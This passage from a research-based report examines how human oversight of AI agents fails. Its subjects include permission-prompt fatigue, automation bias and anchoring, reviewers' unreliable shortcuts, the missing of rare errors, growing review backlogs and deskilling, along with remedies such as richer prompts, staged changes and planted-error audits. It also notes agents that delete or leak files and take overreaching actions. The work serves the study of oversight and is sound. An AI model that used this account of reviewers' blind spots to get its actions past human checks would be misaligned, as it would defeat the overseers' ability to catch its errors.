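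Developers' own accounts fit this explanation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Participants said that how closely they checked an agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the consequences of a mistake. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a stable preference. Someone who approves twenty actions in a row when rushed may still want the agent to keep asking.

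The testers in Anthropic's experiment had even less reason to read carefully, since a bad approval would have almost no consequences for them, so rational neglect is a plausible explanation for the low catch rate at the start of their sessions. Opaque prompts are a less plausible explanation, because Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous. But many commands outside the experiment are much harder to judge.

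### Prompts that don't show the effects

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. Missing or inadequate user review contributed in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both), so review was more often absent than mistaken. The reports show how review fails, but they don't give a rate of harm, because people who lose their files are more likely to post about it than people whose review worked.

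The uninformative prompts showed a command without its effects. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. Approving an ordinary build command may also run a malicious component that reads the user's private keys. A developer could read every such prompt carefully and still approve the harmful ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products are like this, a raw command on a single line.

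People sometimes approve dangerous actions even when the information they need to catch them is on screen. The threat players missed most often in Wauters's game was a command called "npm run analyze", which they approved 65% of the time. The name suggests a harmless analysis of the project, but the command ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script just above the prompt. Most players seem not to have read it, or not to have connected it with the command.

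### Drug alerts and browser warnings

Hospitals have faced the same problem for decades. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss many of the warnings, a habit known as alert fatigue. In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians treating outpatients overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers who checked a sample of the overrides judged only about half of them appropriate.

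Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with poor kidney function at almost the same rate (77% and 78%), but the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. The override rate alone therefore didn't show how often clinicians were right. Interpreting Claude Code's 97% requires a similar check of whether the decisions were right.

Browser warnings show that people don't ignore every interruption. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate and a third of Firefox's.

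Certificate warnings often come from harmless sites that are badly configured, so users probably had good reason to ignore some of them. The gap between the two browsers suggests that design mattered too. For example, Firefox remembered a user's exceptions, while Chrome repeated the warning on the next visit.

### Remedies and what they achieved

Several of the hospital remedies changed what clinicians did. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions. One sorted its alerts into tiers by severity, while the other showed them all the same way. Clinicians at the tiered hospital accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts, against 10% at the other. They also accepted all of the most severe alerts, against 34%, but more because the software blocked those orders than because clinicians paid closer attention. The two hospitals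 may also have differed in other ways.

Blocking dangerous actions can also delay necessary ones. In a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, an alert that was very hard to bypass warned clinicians not to combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% under standard practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

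Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice prominent and the unsafe one harder to find. In 2015 Felt and colleagues reported that the share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, even though most people still didn't understand the threat. This approach works when the software can identify the safer choice. It would be less useful for permission prompts because nearly all the requested actions are harmless, so steering users toward refusal would mostly block good work.

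The obvious remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that a sandbox for Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside it. That saves time, but the figure doesn't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Yan's study gives some reason for doubt. In one condition, an AI model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This raised the share of prompts that were for overreaching actions from 39% to 70%, yet participants blocked 53.9% of those actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people asked about every action. In another condition, participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the share of overreaching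 actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people asked about every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

Yan suggests no single cause for this. The simulated day took only a couple of minutes of decisions, so there could hardly have been much fatigue for fewer prompts to relieve. The study shows that reducing the number of prompts doesn't automatically improve the decisions that remain, but it can't show what fewer prompts would do over a working week.

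There is stronger evidence for giving people better information when they approve actions. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval prompt, each with 20 volunteers. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has copied the raw invoices into the file and asks for approval to send it. An ordinary prompt shows an approved recipient and an unremarkable file name.

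| Prompt | Wrong actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence as well may have helped further, but with so few volunteers, the difference between the last two versions could be chance. The two versions did equally well on violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, with volunteers approving 7 of 30 with each version.

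People took twice as long with the fullest prompt as with the shortest, but the extra time is worth spending when the stakes are high. At $60 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost 28 cents, and the additional false refusals would cost about 29 cents if a good action is worth $5. If a harmful action costs $50,000, the higher catch rate justifies these costs as long as more than about 1 action in 27,000 is harmful. This calculation assumes that people would improve as much when harmful actions are rare as they did when half the requests were wrong, an assumption Hossain and colleagues didn't test.

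Zhong and colleagues tried having users decide on an agent's changes after the effects are visible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds the changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, so the agent can run a command, look at what it did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes remained staged, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Staging can't undo a leaked password, so YoloFS still asks before an agent reads sensitive files. The user also has to spot any harmful staged changes at the end, among everything else the agent has done.

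## Why are people confident in agent work they have not properly checked?

People reviewing an agent's finished work have more time than people answering a permission prompt, and they can read, run and test the work. They still often accept work that is wrong, and feel sure it is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, and in another two it had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning the code broke one of the written requirements but still passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

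Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Rational neglect may explain why people approve prompts without reading them, but it doesn't fully explain why they are confident in work they haven't properly checked. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't deserve much effort, which is a sensible reason to skip a check. But someone who knows she skipped it has little reason to be sure of the result unless the agent is nearly always right. The agent in this study was not that reliable, since half of the programs that passed the tests at the first attempt were defective. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the last three, yet their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely fell, from 4.17 to 4.09.

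Defects were probably far more common in the experiment than in most developers' work, so the same confidence might be more justified in ordinary work. The tasks were also short, and the researchers chose defects that the tests would miss.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Accepting a machine's output unchecked (automation bias) leads people to follow output that is wrong (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission).

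*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two breast-screening experiments, one on errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and one on errors of omission, where they miss what the AI missed. In the first, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. In the second, ten readers looked for cancers with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI had missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. Both experiments contained many more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, so they show that experts can make these errors, but not how often they do in practice. Errors of omission are a particular risk with agents, because a reviewer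 who starts from the agent's own summary sees only the problems the agent noticed.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one encounters. Researchers often measure it by asking for an estimate, showing some advice and asking again. If *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* her final estimate, the weight she gives the advice is

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

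If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, she has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. If she had settled on 60%, the weight would have been 1.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, then repeat them two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence was greater under time pressure and smaller among experts with more professional experience.

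Moving halfway toward advice is a good policy if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as you are, and the AI did make these experts more accurate overall. The harm comes when the advice is wrong. At a rate of about 7%, experts who had been right on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. Following the AI's advice causes both the gains and these errors, and people can't reject only the wrong advice unless they can tell which advice is wrong.

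In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, which are mainly what an overseer is there for, accuracy rose by only 5 points, which could be chance.

People can also become overconfident when an agent agrees with them. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes "false confirmation" in an earlier pathology experiment, where pathologists were less likely to correct their own mistakes when an AI estimate happened to match them. A developer who misreads a requirement in the same way as the agent may likewise take the match as evidence that both are right.

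### Stand-ins for correctness

In these medical experiments the AI gave a single answer, which a person could compare with her own. An agent's work is often too long to check in full, so reviewers look for some sign that it is correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents heavily, 12 of them at one large technology company. Few of them watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, they relied on four shortcuts:

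- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

With the last shortcut, people trust the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. How often participants used AI agents made no difference to how many defects they fixed.

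Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some developers come close, including one who approved every line because coworkers would later make decisions that depended on someone knowing how the code worked.

Whether a shortcut is reasonable depends on how reliably the sign indicates correctness. Suppose that one in five of an agent's programs has a defect. If the tests catch 90% of defects, a program that passes has about a 2% chance of being defective. If they catch 30%, the chance is about 15%, compared with 20% before the tests ran. The developer sees the same green tick in both cases, so she has to know what the tests cover to interpret it. She may not know this if the agent also wrote the tests.

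A reasonable-looking process is weaker evidence that an answer is right than a good test. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In one task, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. It did this six times, and participants noticed in three of those cases. Looking up the prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the totals is a sensible method, but it can still give the wrong answer if one price is a guess.

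In a second study, 12 people judged whether the agent's answers were correct. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed logical or reasonable. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when a flowchart summarised the agent's steps, and 65% when a checklist showed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between displays, which may account for some of the gap.

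### Checks that could not have found the error

Few of the programmers who missed silent defects had simply trusted the agent. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did some checking beyond the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did, which shows how the 43 failures came about:

| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
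| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, an agent had to write a function that adds up a customer's charges, subtracts refunds and leaves out cancelled items. The agent's function ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero and the function returns 50.

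A check is diagnostic if its result would be different if the work had the defect the checker is worried about. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 tasks, and they fixed it in 26 of those (74%). In the other 36 tasks, they fixed it in two, both times by reading and editing the code. The general checks may have done more harm than good if they made participants feel thorough. Running a program three times with the same example feels like verification, but a person learns almost nothing after the first run.

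Asking the agent to check its own code has the same weakness, since the reviewer relies on the agent to decide what could be wrong as well as to do the work. The check can still help if the reviewer understands what the agent tested and what it left out. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, as required, and wrote a test for it, which the code failed.

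### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing the machine's answer distorts people's judgement, an obvious remedy is to have them give their own answer first. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 physicians and final-year medical students in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. They were told that the AI system advising them had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs.

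The researchers controlled the AI's answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, then none. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the system had got worse when asked afterwards for their impressions, and 37.5% said they had noticed a decline when asked directly whether it had changed. Because the task had two possible answers, anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100% there by reversing its advice.

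Review also failed at least one of the two tests of success in every block. At the start, participants with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone (81% against 90%). Later, they did better than the failing AI but worse than the judge-first group did before seeing the AI's advice.

Judging first didn't help. In the last block, where the AI was wrong about every recording, people who had judged first were right 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Anyone who switched to the AI's answer in that block gave up a correct one. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

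Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the judge-first group, unaided accuracy stayed stable, but participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Judging first gives a person something to compare with the AI's answer. When the two disagree, she still has to decide which is wrong, and a claimed accuracy of 96% gives her a strong reason to side with the AI.

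Earlier experiments were more encouraging. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites 2021 work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which found that making people decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. People tended to prefer the less demanding designs, even though they did worse with them. The benefit of deciding first may depend on the task. Someone who is sure of her first answer can keep it when the AI disagrees, but heart sounds are hard to classify, and Schlicker and colleagues' participants rated their own skill as average.

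The heart-sound experiment has limits. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so the AI's errors weren't the only thing that changed. Participants also had none of the other information a doctor has about a patient.

Asking doctors to judge a case before they see an AI system's answer leaves a record of their independent opinions, even if it doesn't improve their decisions. A hospital could check these records for a rise in disagreements with the AI, which might reveal a malfunction that no single doctor had noticed. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect a system's decline. Requiring an independent answer may also help doctors keep their skills.

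### Clearer displays, explanations and participation

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the checklist that had done best in the second. It listed each requirement and marked whether the agent had met it, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four of the agent's answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

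| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary display. The new display helped participants who found an error find it faster, but it made those who missed one more confident that nothing was wrong. With so few participants, this rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance.

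Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the tick marks may be partly responsible. They marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record showed it as met, even if the record was wrong, so a mistake that a reader might have questioned in a long log appeared as a green tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

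Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI. In a 2023 study of people solving mazes with AI help, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations did this when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. For example, a person can follow a highlighted path through a difficult maze in seconds but might need minutes to find it. Sánchez hypothesizes that a similar difference explains why AI helps with some medical tasks and not others, though nobody has tested this directly. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that the AI has marked, but checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

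By this reasoning, an agent that reports the family's savings should link to the page where it found each ticket price and mark any price it estimated. A description of how carefully it searched gives the reader a reason to believe the answer without making it easier to check. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the approval prompts that improved people's decisions also worked mainly by adding facts about the action.

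General training in how AI systems fail may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed written cases and could consult a language model. Those who were given model answers with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately. The training didn't remove this effect, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training reduced it.

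*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, Pista, that involves people while it works. Pista pauses after each significant step, shows the formula it used and lets the user question or change that step before it continues. Sixteen people completed one task with Pista and one with an agent that did everything at once and then summarised it. Several said working step by step had exposed errors they would have missed in a review at the end. One, for example, noticed a formatting decision they wouldn't have thought to check.

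The measured benefits were smaller. Participants met 53% of the task's requirements with Pista and 50% with the ordinary agent. Sessions exposed an average of 2.12 problems with Pista and 1.75 without it, and both figures include some that the software found. Participants understood the work better with Pista, and their explanations of what the agent had done contained about 50% more details. But one participant said that trusting Pista more made them feel less need to check thoroughly. Participation seems to help people follow an agent's reasoning, but there is little evidence so far that it gives them a more accurate result. It also requires the user to be present throughout, which loses much of the benefit of delegation when an agent works for hours.

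### Visible failures and feedback

Several people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they started checking again after they saw a mistake. One began working more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The experiment offers some support for this, although the effect may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from 6, and Dissanayake and colleagues call them suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one, so a failure doesn't seem to make people more careful in general.

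A larger improvement followed the feedback halfway through, which showed participants which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about suggested there might be traps in the others. Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round (about 92% did so in each), but their checks improved. They produced evidence of the defect in 57% of tasks, up from 42%, and recognised it in 54%, up from 31%.

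Everyone received feedback, so practice may account for some of the gain. Still, the gain was larger than any of the displays produced. A company could easily imitate this approach by planting a few harmless errors in the work its reviewers see and telling them afterwards which ones they missed.

### Measuring whether anyone really checked

A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are checking properly could ask them, watch what they do or test them. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment allows a comparison of several measures, because the researchers knew where the defects were:

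| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confidence in the first round (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the second round (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of the time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Participants were highly confident whether or not they had found the defect, so confidence is nearly useless for judging a review. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish successful reviews from failed ones, and eye movements and heart rate didn't do so reliably. Extra checking wasn't much more useful, since almost everyone did some. A log showing that a reviewer opened the file, ran the tests and sent three messages to the agent is therefore poor evidence that she examined the work.

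People's ratings of their own thoroughness are somewhat informative, but only when comparing one person's ratings across tasks. People who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others. But the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point higher, on average, on the task where they fixed the defect. They gave these ratings after finishing, so finding the defect may have made them feel thorough.

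The time spent on a review is a better sign of how carefully someone checked the work, especially if the review is implausibly short. But it depends partly on whether the reviewer finds a defect, because fixing one takes time. Reviewers could also easily fake it if a company began to reward longer reviews. A long pause without typing may mean that the reviewer is reading carefully or has stepped away.

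An auditor learns more from what a reviewer checked than from how many checks the reviewer ran. The auditor can ask what error each test would have revealed, and whether the reviewer tested the requirements where a failure would do the most harm. This takes expertise, but it works even when the auditor doesn't know whether the work contains an error.

An organisation can measure reviewers' catch rate directly by planting errors in the work they check. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts this way as they verified an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar test, in which machine-learning researchers look for 36 errors inserted into a research paper that an agent wrote. Some of the researchers have an AI auditor to help them and others don't, but all receive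 the same paper, so any difference between the two groups can't come from the errors themselves.

The result depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at the billing task but in only 8% of attempts at the hardest task. Planted errors should therefore resemble the agent's real mistakes, including the subtle ones. They should also be rare, because people catch a larger share of errors when they are common.

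## Does human oversight weaken as agents become more capable?

Even a catch rate that a company has measured with planted errors may not last, because a more capable agent changes the job of reviewing it. The agent makes fewer mistakes per action, so people give it more work and may check that work less carefully. The number of mistakes that get past the reviewer depends on all of these:

missed errors = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

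Suppose the online shop replaces its agent with a more capable one:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors made | 20 | 50 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 50% | 15% |
| Errors caught | 10 | 7.5 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 42.5 |

The new agent is four times as reliable, but it does ten times as much work and the reviewer catches a smaller share of its mistakes, so more than four times as many errors get through. She reviews ten times as many actions but catches fewer errors than before. At $1 a review, the cost of each caught error rises from $100 to about $1,330.

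The shop might not notice the problem if it counts only the errors its reviewer catches. Those errors fall from 1% of actions to 0.075%, so the new agent looks 13 times as reliable as the old one.

These numbers are invented, and the total would fall with others if the error rate dropped by a larger factor than the growth in the volume of work multiplied by the growth in the share of errors missed. Here the volume grows tenfold and the share missed grows 1.7-fold, so the error rate would have to drop by more than a factor of 17, to below about 0.12%. If the shop had kept the new agent to 1,000 actions, only about four errors would have got through.

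The harm from weaker review is also limited. If a reviewer catches half of all errors, weaker review can at most double the number missed. So an agent that does ten times the work with less than a twentieth of the error rate leaves fewer missed errors even if nobody reviews its work. The shop should also consider what would otherwise have happened to the other 9,000 actions. If its staff had done them by hand and got 2% wrong, they would have made 180 errors.

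Whether oversight weakens and whether harm increases are therefore separate questions. How much their answers differ depends on the catch rate, which several pressures may lower as agents improve.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005) that volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed a far larger share of the tools when few images contained one. The volunteers also decided much faster that an image contained no tool.

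This haste seems to account for many of the misses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), volunteers who could take back an answer corrected many of their own mistakes. Reviewers of agents might benefit similarly if their approvals took effect after a few seconds and could be withdrawn before then. This would help less if a reviewer never looked properly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and linked missed rare targets mainly to moments when their attention had drifted.

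According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found the effect in laboratory volunteers and also in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

Human oversight depends on how rare each kind of error is, as well as how rare errors are overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in airport luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Developers of agents tend to fix common failures first, which may leave many unusual ones, each so rare that a reviewer has never seen it.

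Part of the decline in the catch rate is what a sensible reviewer would choose. Take the sales manager from the first example, who catches 75% of wrong merges while refusing 5% of right ones, and count a wrong merge as ten times as bad as a wrong refusal. In the standard version of signal detection theory, she minimises the total damage by setting her level of suspicion according to how common wrong merges are:

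| Share of merges that are wrong | Best catch rate | False refusals | Wrong merges missed per 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 68% | 3.2% | 6.4 |
| 0.5% | 45% | 0.7% | 2.8 |

The manager is equally good at telling right merges from wrong ones in both rows. She catches a smaller share of the wrong ones in the second row because they are so rare there that most of her suspicions would be false alarms. The agent's error rate falls by three-quarters, but the number of missed errors falls by only a little more than half. A real reviewer who also rushes or loses focus will do worse.

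### Steady reliability breeds complacency

Complacency is the tendency to watch a machine less closely after it has worked consistently. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested it with a flight simulator. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed the same for some volunteers, either high or low, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had been consistent were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

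Consistency was enough to make the volunteers miss malfunctions, even when the system was consistently poor. A capable agent may be both consistent and good, which gives its user even less reason to check its work. But when the volunteers' only task was to watch for malfunctions, they detected them efficiently, however the system behaved. When they had other tasks, they seem to have moved their attention to the work that needed it, which is reasonable as long as the automation works.

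This is discouraging for oversight of agents because people delegate work to free themselves for something else. A company could pay someone only to watch the agent, so that no other task competes for their attention, but it would lose some of the time the agent saved, and the watcher would still face the boredom of an uneventful job.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while it was working, but made people perform worse when it failed. The losses were most likely when the automation moved from helping people analyse a situation to helping them choose what to do. AI agents are well past that point, since they choose actions and carry them out. The experiments used simpler machines, often in simulations, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size for coding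 or office agents.

### Output can outgrow review

Even an alert reviewer has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. By April 2026 the company had roughly met the target. Developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

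| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If average length grew at the same rate, each reviewer had about three and a half times as many lines to review as before.

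People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to merging. This suggests that reviewers had not come to trust AI-written code and started approving it without proper review. The company ran short of reviewers for all its code, and by April 2026 AI had written about 90% of it.

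Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI were reviewed by someone other than the author, both before and after coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor produced. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Review rates seem to fall most where a few people produce a great deal, regardless of the quality of each change.

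None of this shows that more errors got through. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They estimate that reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. As at the shop, though less sharply, the rate of known failures fell while their total number rose.

There are several possible reasons why the rate didn't rise. The AI-written code may have been better, the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or much of the earlier human review may have prevented few serious errors. The measure could also have missed damage, since He and colleagues point out that it leaves out defects nobody reverses, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. Somebody must also notice a bad change before reversing it, which is less likely when a third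 of changes have had no human reader besides their author. The company adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limit on spending for them, so other companies may find review easier or harder to sustain. Its results are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

### Skills may fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of unused skills in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate work because people do it unreliably, then ask those same people to monitor the machine. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest, and must take over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely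 needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

She also noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the job by running plants by hand, and that later generations couldn't rely on that experience. The same may be true of people who supervise agents. A developer who wrote code for fifteen years before using an agent can still recognise a bad design, but one who starts out with agents may never learn to.

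Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do or judge a task after a machine takes it over. Some of the best evidence about deskilling and modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for precancerous growths called adenomas. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI before and after they started using it in other examinations. The share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, the HMP Global Learning Network reported. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

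The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to AI exposure, so something other than AI exposure may have changed between the periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about blaming AI alone.

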